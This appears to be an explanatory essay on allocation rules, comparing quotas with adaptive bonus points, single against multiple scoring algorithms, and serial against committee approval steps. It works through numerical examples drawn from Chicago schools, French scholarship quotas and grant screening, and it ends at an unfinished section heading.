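A school that wants a mixed intake can use a quota or bonus points. *Adaptive Priority Mechanisms* (Çelebi and Flynn, 2024) compares the two for a school that must set its rule before it knows how well each group will score.

Suppose a school has 100 places and 100 minority applicants, whose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. It also has many majority applicants, who are equally likely each year to all score 60 or all score 80. On score alone, the school would admit 40 minority students when the majority applicants score 60 and 20 when they score 80. The admitted students' scores would total 7,500 on average.

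With a 20-point bonus, the school admits minority students who score above 40 in years when majority students score 60, and above 60 in years when majority students score 80. It admits 60 minority students in the first case and 40 in the second, and the combined score of all admitted students averages 7,300. If the school instead reserves 50 seats for minority students and fills those first, it admits exactly 50 every year, and the combined score averages 7,250.

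The bonus yields a higher total score on average because the number of minority students it admits varies with the majority's scores. When the majority scores 60, the bonus admits ten more minority students than the quota does. Those students average 45, so the school loses 150 points. When the majority scores 80, the bonus admits ten fewer minority students. Those ten would have averaged 55, so the school gains 250 points. Averaged over the two kinds of year, the bonus is ahead by 50 points. Çelebi and Flynn call this advantage positive selection, because the bonus admits more minority students when they score relatively well.

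The quota's advantage is its guarantee. A school may dislike swings in the number of minority students, for instance because a small group can feel isolated. Suppose it subtracts a penalty from the total equal to half of β times the variance in minority admissions, where a higher β means a stronger dislike of swings. Under the bonus, admissions are always ten above or ten below the average of 50, so the variance is 100 and

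value of the bonus = 7,300 − 50β, value of the quota = 7,250.

The two tie at β = 1. Below that the bonus is better, and above it the quota is.

The bonus can also shrink as the school admits more minority students. At β = 1, the best bonus is 70 points minus the number of minority students admitted. When majority students score 60, the school admits 55 minority students, because the 55th scores 45 and gets a bonus of 15, for a total of 60. When majority students score 80, it admits 45 minority students, because the 45th scores 55 and gets a bonus of 25, for a total of 80.

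| Rule | Minority students admitted | Average total | After the penalty, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bonus of 20 | 60 or 40 | 7,300 | 7,250 |
| Quota of 50 | 50 | 7,250 | 7,250 |
| Shrinking bonus | 55 or 45 | 7,287.5 | 7,275 |

The shrinking bonus beats both by 25 points, and setting it takes less foresight. A quota of 50 is best only because majority scores average 70. If they averaged 75, the best quota would be 47 or 48, but the formula for the shrinking bonus would stay the same.

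The order of filling places also matters. Suppose the school fills 80 open places first and then reserves 20 for minority students. When the majority scores 60, minority students win 40 open places and then take the 20 reserved ones. When the majority scores 80, they win 20 open places and then take the 20 reserved ones. The school therefore admits 60 or 40 minority students, the same as with the 20-point bonus. A reserve filled last can have the same effect as bonus points, so the number of minority students admitted can vary even though people expect a quota to fix it.

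### Weitzman's argument and the general theorem

The reasoning goes back to the economist Martin Weitzman's 1974 article *Prices vs. Quantities*. A regulator who wants less pollution can charge a fee for each tonne or limit the number of tonnes. The regulator can know in advance either what the last tonne avoided will cost a firm, by charging a fee, or how much firms will pollute, by setting a limit, but not both. Weitzman showed that the fee is better when the cost of avoiding each further tonne rises faster than the benefit falls, and that the limit is better when the benefit falls faster.

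Bonus points work like the fee, and a quota works like the limit. Çelebi and Flynn prove that the two problems match formally. In the example, each further minority student scores one point less than the one before, so the score lost by admitting one more rises by 1 each time. The benefit of admitting one more falls by β each time, so the two rules tie at β = 1.

Their general theorem covers an authority that values both high scores and the number of people admitted from each group, and that is uncertain how the groups will score. A fixed bonus gives the best possible result in every year only if the authority is risk-neutral over diversity, meaning it values the fiftieth person from a group as much as the first. A quota does so only if the authority is so risk-averse that no gain in scores could make up for missing its target, and it sees no added value in exceeding the target. Even then,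 the authority has to fill the reserved places before the open ones. In all other cases, both do worse than an adaptive priority, a bonus that depends on how many people from the group the authority has admitted. If the authority knew in advance how everybody would score, a well-chosen bonus or quota would do just as well.

Fixed bonuses have caused trouble when scores shifted. Çelebi and Flynn cite Vietnam, where university applicants from disadvantaged groups receive extra points. In 2017 the exams were unexpectedly easy, and some students with top marks missed the places they wanted, which led to a public backlash.

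A defender of optimisation could accept the theorem, since an adaptive priority also ranks people by a number and maximises a stated aim. But an applicant's number now depends partly on who else applies, so the authority has to decide openly how much it values the mix of recipients.

### How much Chicago could gain

Chicago filled its open places first, so by the theorem no set of preferences could make its plan the best available while scores remained uncertain. To estimate how much better the city could do, Çelebi and Flynn assumed that it had chosen the best reserve sizes for its own aims, and inferred from those sizes how it traded scores against an equal balance of the four tiers. Their adaptive plan for Payton gives every tier the same schedule of extra points, out of 900: 128 when the tier holds 10% of the places, 74 at 25% and none at 45%.

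The adaptive plan's gain was equivalent to 2.1 points on the average score. It would recover 37.5% of the 5.6 points that the city's plan lost by falling short of a balanced intake. The gain is 2.3 times the estimated gain from a 2012 reform that raised each tier's reserve from 15% to 17.5%, and is equivalent to moving about nine places a year from tier 4 to tier 1.

That equivalence describes only the size of the gain. The adaptive plan would admit fewer pupils from tiers 1 and 4 than the city did, and more from tier 3, whose applicants scored well relative to the number of places they held. People who support the reserves mainly to help the poorest neighbourhoods might not see this as an improvement.

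The percentage also depends heavily on assumptions about Chicago's aims. When Çelebi and Flynn tried two other sets of aims, including one in which only under-representation counts as a loss, the recovered share fell to 8.7% and 9.7%. A third check, which assumed that the city chose one reserve size for all tiers, gave at least 26.2%. The 37.5% figure comes from the 2023 version of *Adaptive Priority Mechanisms*, whose abstract described the possible gains as considerable. In the abstract of the 2025 version, Çelebi and Flynn keep the theorem but present Chicago only as an illustration, with no figure for the gain. There is much stronger evidence for some improvement than for any particular size.

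### Scholarship quotas in France

France introduced quotas across higher education in 2018 with Parcoursup, the national platform through which students apply. Each programme must offer a minimum share of its places to scholarship holders, who qualify through low family income, not marks. The minimum is their share of the programme's applicants plus 2 percentage points, and never less than 5%. If they make up 20% of applicants, the quota is 22%.

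Gleyo (2025), in *Quotas for scholarship recipients*, compared scholarship holders with similar students without scholarships before the change (2014 to 2017) and after (2018 to 2020). He measured a programme's prestige by the average school-leaving marks of the students it admitted. Among students in the general academic track, the quotas moved scholarship holders into slightly more prestigious programmes, and the effect lasted through 2020. Scholarship holders also rose on waiting lists compared with similar applicants.

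Gleyo found no robust effect on whether scholarship holders entered higher education, where they applied, or their marks in the final school exams. His results contradict official reports that had credited the quotas with encouraging more ambitious applications. However, the number of scholarship holders was rising each year, so the students he compared before and after the change may have differed in ways he could not fully correct for.

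The formula explains much of the modest result. Because each quota is based on the programme's own applicants, the programmes that attract the fewest scholarship holders have the lowest quotas. A programme where 4% of applicants hold scholarships needs to reach only 6%. In Gleyo's simulations, the 2 points added to the applicant share almost doubled the number of scholarship holders who changed programme because of the quotas, so a larger margin would probably have had a larger effect. Since the French quotas require little of programmes, their small effect is weak evidence against stricter quotas.

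### Objections and replies

Critics object that a quota can override scores when it should not. In the worked example, when the majority scores 80, the last minority student admitted under the quota scores 50, a gap of 30 points. Under the fixed bonus, the gap never exceeds 20. A school that finds a 30-point gap unacceptable has good reason to prefer a bonus, either fixed or shrinking.

A rigid cap on majority pupils can hurt the minority pupils it is meant to help. Suppose North school has two places and South school has one. Emil and Farah, from the majority, both want North, and Gita, from the minority, wants South. Without a cap, all three get their first choice. If North can admit only one majority pupil, it rejects Farah, who then applies to South. South ranks her above Gita, so Gita has to take the empty place at North, and the only minority pupil is worse off than she was without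 the cap.

A reserve avoids this problem if other pupils may use it when no minority pupil wants it. Gita does not apply to North, so Farah keeps her place there and nobody is worse off. *Reconciling Affirmative Action and Merit in India* (2026) traces the problem with caps to Kojima in 2012 and the solution to Hafalir and colleagues in 2013. *Credibility in school choice* (2026) adds that, when pupils can see only some of the results, an authority has fewer ways to break its own rules unnoticed with such reserves than with the corresponding caps.

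The complaint about crudely drawn groups is harder to answer. Ellison and Pathak found that better use of neighbourhood data, together with information on which pupils qualify for subsidised lunches, could raise the efficiency of Chicago's plan from 28% to 44% at Payton and from 22% to 39% at Northside. Even far more elaborate formulas that did not use race added little further improvement. The city had avoided data on individual pupils partly because it doubted that the data would stay reliable once places depended on them.

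That limit matters because US law restricts the use of race. The Supreme Court ruled in 2003 that public institutions may use race only where they have a compelling interest that they cannot achieve in a race-neutral way. In 2007 it struck down race-based school plans in Seattle and in Jefferson County, Kentucky. Using bonus points does not avoid the restriction, since the Court also rejected the University of Michigan's 20-point bonus for minority applicants in *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003). In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) it went further and ruled against race-conscious admissions at two universities.

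Neighbourhood and income quotas are the usual alternative to racial quotas, and Chicago and France have used them on a large scale, but they are not close substitutes. Ellison and Pathak estimate that racial quotas at the levels Chicago used before 2010 would have made 28% of Payton's intake Black, against 15% under the neighbourhood tiers, with the same average score. Çelebi and Flynn suggest that a shrinking bonus may be easier to defend in public, because every group can have the same schedule and gets more points only when few of its members get in. The bonus would still have to use groups that the law allows.

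### What a quota leaves to the score

Within each group, the score still decides who gets a place. If coaching raises scores on Payton's exam, the reserved places in tier 1 go to the best-coached pupils in tier 1. If a housing algorithm underrates people who have moved often, a quota for wheelchair users does not correct this for wheelchair users who have moved often. For applicants near their group's cut-off, the algorithm is as decisive as it would be without the quota.

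Using more groups would narrow the range over which the score determines the outcome, but each new group needs its own share, and each new boundary can separate people who are nearly alike. Hard categories cause the same problem in organ allocation. An agency can instead reserve shares for different aims, such as urgent need and long waiting. This helps when people disagree about values, but the agency then needs a way to rank candidates within each share.

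A quota also leaves open whether to select by score at all. According to the Manhattan Institute's *Selective Success*, Chicago's mayor and some school board members have threatened since December 2023 to close the selective schools, arguing that they deepen segregation and hold back other schools. Changing the tiers would not resolve that complaint, because the score would still separate the pupils who get in from their neighbours who do not.

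## The case for several competing scoring systems

Supporters of competing scoring systems want several scores to rank candidates, whereas a quota leaves the ranking to one score. They say this is fairer, because a mistake in one system then takes away only one of a candidate's chances instead of all of them. They also say it is more accurate, because several systems can find good candidates whom a single system would miss.

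### Rejected everywhere for no good reason

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) begin by arguing that employers do not wrong applicants merely by choosing among them arbitrarily. By "arbitrarily" they mean using a method that serves the employer's own aims poorly, such as interviewing only people with purple shoelaces. They reason that an employer has no duty to applicants to pursue its own aims efficiently. They make exceptions for broken promises, discrimination by race or sex, and areas such as criminal justice.

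Creel and Hellman judge a hiring method differently when many employers use it. Machine-learning systems can pick up accidental patterns in their training data. One system seemed to diagnose pneumonia from lung scans, but it had learned to recognise the word "PORTABLE", which was stamped on images from the scanner used for ambulance patients. A hiring system might similarly learn to reject graduates of a particular college because the few in its data happened to do badly. If every firm uses that system, those graduates lose every possible job instead of just one, for a reason that does not help the firms. Creel and Hellman argue that exclusion from work or credit on this scale needs a justification, which an accidental pattern cannot supply and even an accurate rule may not.

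According to Jain and colleagues, more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies and eight of the ten largest US federal agencies already use the same service to screen résumés.

Creel and Hellman want to stop the same mistake from recurring everywhere. They do not propose finding the individual mistakes, since an agency that could identify the people it misjudged would not have misjudged them. In their example, ten of 1,000 applicants are qualified. One algorithm accepts nine of them and misses Juan, while an equally accurate one misses Alice. If every firm uses the first algorithm, Juan never gets an interview. Creel and Hellman would keep several algorithms of similar accuracy and pick one at random for each decision, so that Alice and Juan both have a chance and the employer loses little or nothing.

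Jain and colleagues place this concern within the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's wider theory of bottlenecks. A bottleneck is severe if it affects many people and opportunities and is strict, meaning an absolute bar rather than a mild preference. It is legitimate if it is well justified. Jain and colleagues hold that severe bottlenecks need attention first, even when they are legitimate. On this view, proving that a single score is accurate does not fully justify using it across a whole field.

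A field could have many algorithms, criteria or decision-makers and still reward the same small group. Jain and colleagues conclude that the only variety needed is for people with different characteristics to have several chances at goods they value. They imagine a rich society where one algorithm gives a good life to the top 99% and changes each year, so that a different 1% miss out. This society has one decision-maker and one criterion, but nobody misses out for long. Several scoring systems are therefore only one way to provide those chances, and a single algorithm with some randomness might work as well.

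### The same number of people miss out

Hedden and Raghavan reply that a shared algorithm does not shut more people out. Suppose firms hire in turn from one ranking. The first firm takes the top candidate, which leaves the runner-up at the top of the list for the next firm. A candidate rejected by one firm can still be hired by another, and the number of people without a job depends on the number of jobs.

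Their smallest example has three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms with one job each. A shared algorithm can rank the candidates in six ways, and C misses out in the two that put C last. If each firm has its own algorithm, there are 36 pairs of rankings. C misses out when the first firm ranks A or B first, which happens in four of its six rankings, and the second firm ranks C below the other remaining candidate, which happens in three of its six. C therefore misses out in 12 of the 36 pairs. If all rankings are equally likely, C's chance of missing out is one in three under both systems.

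A similar argument about groups also fails, because separate algorithms can shut out a whole group even if not all of them rank it last. For example, a candidate whom every algorithm ranks second can still end up without a job if each algorithm ranks a different candidate first. Hedden and Raghavan find that whether shared or separate algorithms are more likely to shut out a group depends on how the available algorithms rank groups. If every available algorithm would put some group last, sharing one is certain to shut some group out, while using separate ones might not. If no algorithm would do so, a shared one never shuts out a whole group, but separate ones still could by chance.

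Separate algorithms can also reject the same people year after year, as critics fear a shared algorithm will. Suppose two firms each hire one person. One ranks the candidates A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A, so the firms hire A and C. If both rankings reverse the next year, the firms hire C and A, and B is still out of work. If the firms had shared a ranking, reversing it would have given the last candidate a job.

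The rebuttal depends on each person taking only one place, but a researcher can sometimes hold several grants. Suppose three funders each give ten grants to the same 100 applicants. If the funders use the same ranking and don't limit how many grants a person may hold, the same ten people win all 30 grants and 90 get nothing. If the three rankings were unrelated, about 73 would get nothing. Hedden and Raghavan accept this point for film awards, which one actor can sweep, although they expect award shows to avoid repeating one another. The rebuttal also leaves out the value of having a person read an unsuccessful application. In later work, Creel counts having an application read as an opportunity in itself, while Hedden and Raghavan think it is usually worth little to somebody who does not get the job.

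For jobs, flats and school places, the rebuttal shows that a shared algorithm does not leave more people with nothing. But people may still miss out for bad reasons, such as the stamp on a scan. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, also point out that the number of people left out stays the same, but they show that different people are left out. In their main model, a shared score is more likely to leave out candidates whom the firms would have chosen with perfect information. The fairness argument then rests largely on whether several systems choose more accurately than one.

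### Two firms and a better algorithm

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that two firms can each be right to adopt a more accurate algorithm and still hire worse people overall. The firms have one job each and hire in random order. Each can have its own staff rank the candidates or use an algorithm that is also available to its rival. The staff rankings are independent, but if both firms use the algorithm, they get the same ranking.

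Suppose the three candidates are worth 200, 100 and 0 points to either firm. Staff and the algorithm both make random mistakes when ranking them. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely, multiplying its likelihood by 0.5 for staff and 0.46 for the algorithm. Staff then put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60%. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire.

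| This firm uses | Rival uses its staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its staff | 124.1 | 122.9 |
| The algorithm | 127.7 | 123.6 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and average 123.6 points. They would have averaged 124.1 if both had relied on their staff. Sharing a ranking hurts the second firm to hire, because it has to take the next name on a list the first firm has already used. A ranking of its own would add new evidence about who is best.

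Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, for any level of staff accuracy, there is some more accurate algorithm that two competing firms will both adopt even though it leaves them jointly worse off. The proof requires two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. Second, a firm hiring second must find better candidates left over when the first firm has used a less accurate ranking.

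The loss may be small and occur only within a narrow range of accuracy. In the example, each firm loses half a point, but both would be better off sharing the algorithm if it put the best candidate first 61% of the time instead of 60%. The theorem shows that greater accuracy for each user does not guarantee better results for all of them, but it does not show that most shared algorithms do harm.

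*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) examines the worst case when firms choose freely and describes the result as rather reassuring. Hedden and Raghavan report that, in a more general version of the model, the best possible total value is never more than twice what firms achieve by choosing for themselves, and that the gap is usually much smaller. Since a limit of two still allows half the possible value to be lost, the reassurance comes mainly from the smaller gap in ordinary cases.

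### Many firms and very large errors

With many firms, the advantage of separate scores can be much larger. In the Peng and Garg model, every candidate has a true value, and a firm sees that value plus a random error. Each firm makes an offer to everybody above its cut-off, and candidates accept the offer they like best. A candidate therefore gets a job under separate scores if at least one of their scores clears the cut-off, whereas under a shared score everything depends on that one score.

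Choosing people by their highest score can work very well when several firms score them independently. Suppose errors are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, and Alice's true value is 0.6 while Bob's is 0.5. A single score puts Bob ahead about 40% of the time. If 25 firms score both of them independently, Bob's highest score beats Alice's only about 3% of the time. With so many tries, each of them is almost sure to get one error close to the maximum of 0.5, so luck makes little difference between them. Peng and Garg prove that, as the number of firms grows, only the best candidates get jobs, even if each firm's scores are poor. Adding firms does not improve the selection if they all use the same score.

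This holds when errors have thin tails, meaning that very large errors are extremely rare. This includes errors that follow a bell curve, although the improvement is slower for them. Peng and Garg (2024) show in *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets* that the result reverses when errors have long tails.

Suppose the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x. With many firms, the cut-off has to be very high, since otherwise too many people would clear it somewhere. If it is 100 points above Bob's true value, he has a 1% chance of clearing it at a given firm. Alice, who is one point better, needs an error of 99, so her chance is 1/99, or about 1.01%, and her advantage almost disappears. As the number of firms grows, everybody's chance of a place approaches the same figure, and the market does no better than a lottery and worse than one shared score. Errors with an exponential distribution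 fall between the two cases. In simulations with 2,000 students and 1,000 places, adding more colleges with such errors barely changed who got in.

Each additional scoring system creates another list that an error, such as a misplaced decimal point, could put an ordinary candidate at the top of. An authority that wants to use several systems therefore needs to know how often they make huge mistakes, as well as how accurate they are on average. Checking extreme scores before acting on them would reduce this risk.

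Separate scores also have drawbacks for applicants. Peng and Garg find that under a shared score, everyone who gets a place gets their first choice, because anyone whose score meets one cut-off meets them all. Under separate scores, more people have to settle for a lower choice. A strong candidate may still prefer separate scores, because a shared score might leave them without a place.

Separate scores also favor people who apply more often, because each application is another chance at a lucky score. Under a shared score, extra applications bring no advantage. In one recent year of US college admissions, students who sent 15 or more applications through the main shared platform were 2.5 times as likely as others to have attended a private high school.

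### Averaging the scores

Hedden and Raghavan argue that a single algorithm can have the benefits of many if it combines them in an ensemble. They tested this by simulating firms hiring from a pool of 1,000 candidates whose true values followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each score had an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. In one version the firms hired in turn, and in another they had ten jobs each and the candidates chose among their offers. In both, the firms hired the best people when they all used an ensemble that averaged their scores. They did almost as well with separate scores, and worst with one ordinary shared score.

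The table illustrates the differences, using the same spread of values and errors. It shows the average benefit among those selected when there are many candidates, places for a tenth of them, and ten scorers. In the last column, half of each scorer's error variance comes from an error shared by all ten.

| Method | Independent errors | Half of the error variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| One score | 1.57 | 1.57 |
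| A place for anyone above the cut-off on any of ten scores | 1.68 | 1.62 |
| Average of the ten scores | 1.73 | 1.65 |
| Perfect information | 1.75 | 1.75 |

Averaging does best because it uses all ten scores for every candidate, while the second method relies on the highest one. Correlated errors cut the gain from separate scores from 0.11 to 0.05 and also reduce the gain from averaging. Both gains therefore depend heavily on how much real scoring systems differ. When errors have long tails, one absurd score can dominate the average, so the median, or middle score, would be safer.

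Hedden and Raghavan concede that building an ensemble may be impractical. One firm might give candidates a personality test while another looks at their social media, and a central designer may not find it worth paying for both. To combine the judgement of hiring managers, the designer would have to ask every manager about every candidate, which would defeat the purpose of having an algorithm. They expect competition to help in such cases, because a firm can profit by finding good people whom the common algorithm overlooks.

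### Learning from the people selected

Agencies often learn the outcomes only for the people they selected. A research funder sees what its grants produced but not what the rejected projects would have produced. If its score underrates a certain kind of project, the funder may never collect the evidence needed to correct the score. Hedden and Raghavan consider this failure to explore perhaps the strongest objection to a shared algorithm.

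The comparison between shared and separate algorithms uses a standard model called a bandit problem, named after a slang term for slot machines. People repeatedly choose between two options with unknown success rates, and each person picks the one with the better record so far. If the better option has an unlucky start, everyone may abandon it and never discover the mistake. Under a shared algorithm, everyone sees all past results. Under separate algorithms, the population is divided into groups that see only their own results and a small amount of starting evidence common to all groups.

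In simulations of 1,000 choices, dividing people into more groups made the combined record more likely to identify the better option. Hedden and Raghavan also prove that separate algorithms do better in the long run. Suppose the starting evidence gives each group a 20% chance of settling permanently on the worse option. With one shared algorithm, the combined record points to the worse option 20% of the time. With five separate groups, at least one will usually settle on each option, and the combined record will show which is better. The record is misleading only if all five groups settle on the worse option, which has a probability of 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%.

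This measures what somebody could learn from the combined records, not how well the groups do. Each of the five groups still has a 20% chance of getting stuck with the worse option. Unless somebody combines the records and acts on them, the share of people who get the worse option will eventually be the same, on average, as under a shared algorithm.

Hiring differs from this model because two firms cannot employ the same person, so even firms with a shared ranking must try candidates lower down the list. Hedden and Raghavan therefore simulated 200 rounds of hiring from 100 candidates, with every firm seeing all the results after each round. Firms with separate systems each began with their own five observations of each candidate, while firms with a shared system all began with the same five. The firms with separate systems hired better people over the 200 rounds, and judging by the combined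 evidence at the end also led to fewer mistakes about candidates.

Part of that advantage comes from the set-up, because ten separate systems begin with 50 observations of each candidate between them, while a shared system begins with five. A fairer comparison is with an ensemble that starts with all 50. That ensemble hired much better people than the separate systems did and ended with about equally good evidence, so separate systems showed no clear advantage in exploration when both sides had the same information.

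A single algorithm can also explore deliberately by giving extra points to candidates whose estimates are uncertain. Hedden and Raghavan cite research on hiring data from a Fortune 500 company, in which such an algorithm selected a more diverse group than algorithms that picked the candidates with the highest estimates. They doubt that every user would accept this approach, since it gives up some quality now to learn for later decisions, but many large online platforms already experiment this way.

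*The Shared Discovery Paradox* (2026) suggests, as a compromise, sharing the information but varying the actions. A company could rank its research projects using everything it knows and still reserve some laboratory capacity for ideas that most of its experts doubt. This quota would produce the exploration that separate scoring systems otherwise provide by accident.

### What an ensemble does to control

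Ensembles do well on accuracy. But many supporters of using several scoring systems also want to prevent any one system from deciding everything, and an ensemble only partly does this.

If a city averages ten algorithms, each will rarely be pivotal. But the average itself acts as a single scorer with an influence of 1. The people who choose its components, set their weights and define the outcome they predict control every decision. A fault in the step that combines the scores affects everybody, as the untested software change did in the UK liver scheme in 2019. If every city adopts the same ensemble, that recreates the monoculture.

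Averaging also lets most of the algorithms outweigh one that disagrees. Suppose one algorithm gives a household 95 points and the other nine give it 60. Its average is 63.5, so it loses to a household with 70 points from all ten. If each algorithm instead filled a tenth of the flats from its own list, the first household would probably get one. Which result is better depends on why the scores differ. If the high score is a random mistake, averaging correctly discounts it. If only that algorithm takes account of why the household has moved so often, averaging discounts the most useful information the city has. And if the algorithms are designed for different aims, such as rewarding long waits and relieving urgent need, the average doesn't estimate any true value.

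*Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) raises a further doubt by examining cases in which a fixed number of places can go to many different sets of people with equally good results. Searching among models that perform about equally well finds only some of these allocations, and those it finds tend to leave out the same people. Ensembles do not represent the full range either. This also weakens Creel and Hellman's proposal to draw one of the equally accurate algorithms at random, because that will not help Juan if they all miss him.

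### Several organisations or one authority

Most of these results are about firms that choose separately, so they may not apply to a housing office or transplant service that runs several scorers itself.

The trap that Kleinberg and Raghavan describe arises only between rivals, because an authority that fills both jobs has no reason to adopt a method that lowers their combined value. The statistical part of their argument still applies to a single authority. Kleinberg and Raghavan imagine a committee that has to hire two people. It can take the top two from one ranking, or it can hire the first and meet again the next day to make a fresh ranking for the second. In the earlier example, two hires from one staff ranking are worth 242.9 points in total, while hires from two independent rankings are worth 248.3, so the committee gains by meeting again as long as the second ranking really is independent.

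The finding that many thin-tailed scores identify the best candidates also holds when a single authority gives places to people who clear the cut-off on any list. But the authority has all the scores, so it can average them and usually do better, whereas competing firms would have to share their assessments first. People who apply more often lose their advantage, because every applicant appears on every list.

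The exclusion argument applies differently when one office uses several lists, because a rejected household still has no other office to try. In Jain and colleagues' terms, the bottleneck affects as many people as before but becomes less strict, because a low score from one algorithm no longer excludes a household by itself.

Competition gives a public authority much less protection. Hedden and Raghavan expect rival firms to seek out people whom a common algorithm undervalues, but no rival housing office profits by finding a family that the first one wrongly turned down. A public authority that wants a second view has to commission one. It is then well placed to compare the results of both systems, a step that the bandit theorem leaves to an outside observer. For example, a research funder could let two models each choose half of its grants for several years, then compare the results of all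 the grants and revise both models.

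## The case for separate approval steps

With several scoring systems, a candidate whom one system underrates may still succeed through another. An approval step usually has the opposite effect, because a human reviewer can reject a candidate the algorithm picked. Supporters argue that a second judgment can stop bad choices and that it makes a person accountable for the result. Whether it improves the choices depends on how often the algorithm and the reviewer err, and on how much harm each kind of error does.

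### Two hurdles or two chances

The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1984), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, assumed that everyone who screens projects rejects some good ones and accepts some bad ones, and compared two ways of arranging the screeners. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if a lower office and then a higher office approve it. In a polyarchy, any one office can approve a project, so a project rejected by one office can still be approved by another. They likened the two to electrical components wired in series and in parallel. In a follow-up, *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), they added the committee, in which every member reviews every project and a set number must approve.

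An algorithm followed by a human approval step is a hierarchy. An appeal is closer to a polyarchy, because it gives a second chance to people the algorithm has turned down.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a training grant, and 300 of them would make good use of it. Each screener, whether a person or an algorithm, passes 80% of these good candidates and 30% of the other 700. The screeners make their mistakes independently. One screener then passes 240 good candidates and 210 bad ones. If a second screener must also approve, 80% of the 240 and 30% of the 210 remain, which is 192 good and 63 bad. The second screener removes 147 bad candidates but also 48 good ones.

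If either approval is enough, a good candidate fails only when both screeners reject, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. So 288 good candidates and 357 bad ones pass. In a committee of three where two must approve, a good candidate has an 89.6% chance of passing and a bad one has a 21.6% chance. In general, if k of n screeners must approve and each approves with probability p, the chance of passing is the sum of C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ for every j from k to n, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j screeners out of n.

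The table shows each rule's net value if a bad choice is worth −1 and a good choice is worth either 1 or 4, assuming the agency can fund everyone who passes.

| Rule | Good candidates passed | Bad candidates passed | Net value, good choice worth 1 | Net value, good choice worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One screener | 240 | 210 | 30 | 750 |
| Two in series | 192 | 63 | 129 | 705 |
| Either of two | 288 | 357 | −69 | 795 |
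| Two of three | 269 | 151 | 118 | 924 |

When good and bad choices matter equally, two screeners in series is the best of these four rules. When a good choice is worth 4, losing 48 good candidates outweighs removing 147 bad ones, so adding a second screener in series is worse than using one alone. The committee is then best, because one mistaken rejection does not eliminate a good candidate.

*Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah, 1991) explains how to find the best rule for any committee. For each number of approvals, the agency calculates how likely a candidate is to be good, and it accepts candidates with that number if doing so is worthwhile on average. With three screeners, the 1,000 candidates divide as follows:

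| Approvals | Good candidates | Bad candidates | Share who are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 154 | 19 | 89% |
| Two | 115 | 132 | 47% |
| One | 29 | 309 | 9% |
| None | 2 | 240 | 1% |

If good and bad choices matter equally, a group is worth accepting when more than half its members are good, so all three screeners should have to approve. This gives a net value of 135, slightly more than with two screeners in series. A fourth approval step would lower it to 117. If a good choice matters four times as much as a bad one, a group is worth accepting when more than a fifth of its members are good, so two approvals are enough.

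### When the algorithm is already good

Sah and Stiglitz prove that a committee should require fewer approvals when the candidates are better to begin with. This matters for approval steps because the reviewer sees only people the algorithm has already selected.

Suppose the algorithm improves until it passes 90% of good candidates and only 5% of bad ones. It now selects 270 good candidates and 35 bad ones, for a net value of 235 if each good choice adds one and each bad choice subtracts one. A human reviewer who still passes 80% of good candidates and 30% of bad ones would remove about 25 of the bad and 54 of the good, lowering the net value to about 206. The reviewer is as skilled as before but has few bad choices left to stop. An approval step that improves on a mediocre algorithm can therefore do harm once the algorithm gets better.

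Hurdles can also keep out good candidates that look unusual. Sah suggests that screeners are especially likely to reject very good ideas that are unfamiliar, so a strict hierarchy may hold back innovation. His example is Fischer Black and Myron Scholes's paper on pricing financial options, which two economics journals rejected before one of them reversed its decision. A research funder that requires every reviewer's approval faces the same risk.

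### When the number of places is fixed

Sah and Stiglitz's organisations can accept every project that passes, but in an allocation decision the number of flats, livers or grants is usually fixed, so when one candidate loses a place, another gets it.

Suppose the agency has only 100 grants and draws lots among the candidates who pass. With one screener, about 53 grants go to good candidates. That number is 45 if either of two screeners can approve a candidate, 64 if two of three must approve, and 75 if two screeners in series must both approve. Because the agency awards all 100 grants under every rule, the strictest rule does best whether a good choice is worth 1 or 4. A good candidate whom the second screener wrongly rejects still gets no grant, but the grant probably goes to another good candidate.

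A shortage of grants strengthens the case for an approval step, as long as enough candidates pass to use all the grants. With 400 grants and two screeners in series, only 255 candidates would pass both, leaving 145 grants unused.

However, an agency with a numerical score can be stricter at lower cost by raising its cut-off instead of hiring a reviewer. The reviewer is worth having only if they know something the score leaves out, and a defender of the single score would rather add that information to the score. Some of what each screener knows is also lost when they pass on only a yes or a no. Sah and Stiglitz accept this, and assume that people cannot fully share their information. That assumption fits a caseworker who has met the family better than one who reads the same form the algorithm uses.

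### The price of each review

A hierarchy saves work because the second screener reviews only the candidates who pass the first. In the example, two screeners in series need 1,450 reviews, compared with 3,000 for a committee of three whose members all read every file.

Suppose each review subtracts 0.05 from net value, and good and bad choices each have a weight of 1. The net value of two screeners in series then falls from 129 to about 57. Three in series yield only 49, so adding the third no longer helps. A single screener and the committee would both have negative net value. If a good choice has a weight of 4, the committee still has the highest net value, 774, after the same deduction for each review.

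When an algorithm that costs almost nothing to run screens applicants first, the agency pays only for the 450 reviews by a person. This explains why so many agencies put the algorithm first. It also means that no person reviews the other 550 of the 1,000 applicants, including 60 good ones.

An agency could instead have its reviewers hear appeals from these 550. Suppose all 60 good candidates appeal, but only 98 of the 490 bad ones do. Reviewers as accurate as before would read only 158 files and restore 48 good candidates and about 29 bad ones, a gain of 19 before costs. The gain depends on good candidates being much more likely to appeal than bad ones. If everybody appealed, the result would be the "either of two" rule, which did worst in the first table when both kinds of choice mattered equally.

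Reviews also take time. Sah and Stiglitz point out that a hierarchy causes the longest delays, because each level waits for the one below, while committee members can work at the same time. A few weeks may matter little for a research grant, but a surgeon in the UK liver scheme has 45 minutes to answer an offer.

### When reviewers make the same mistakes

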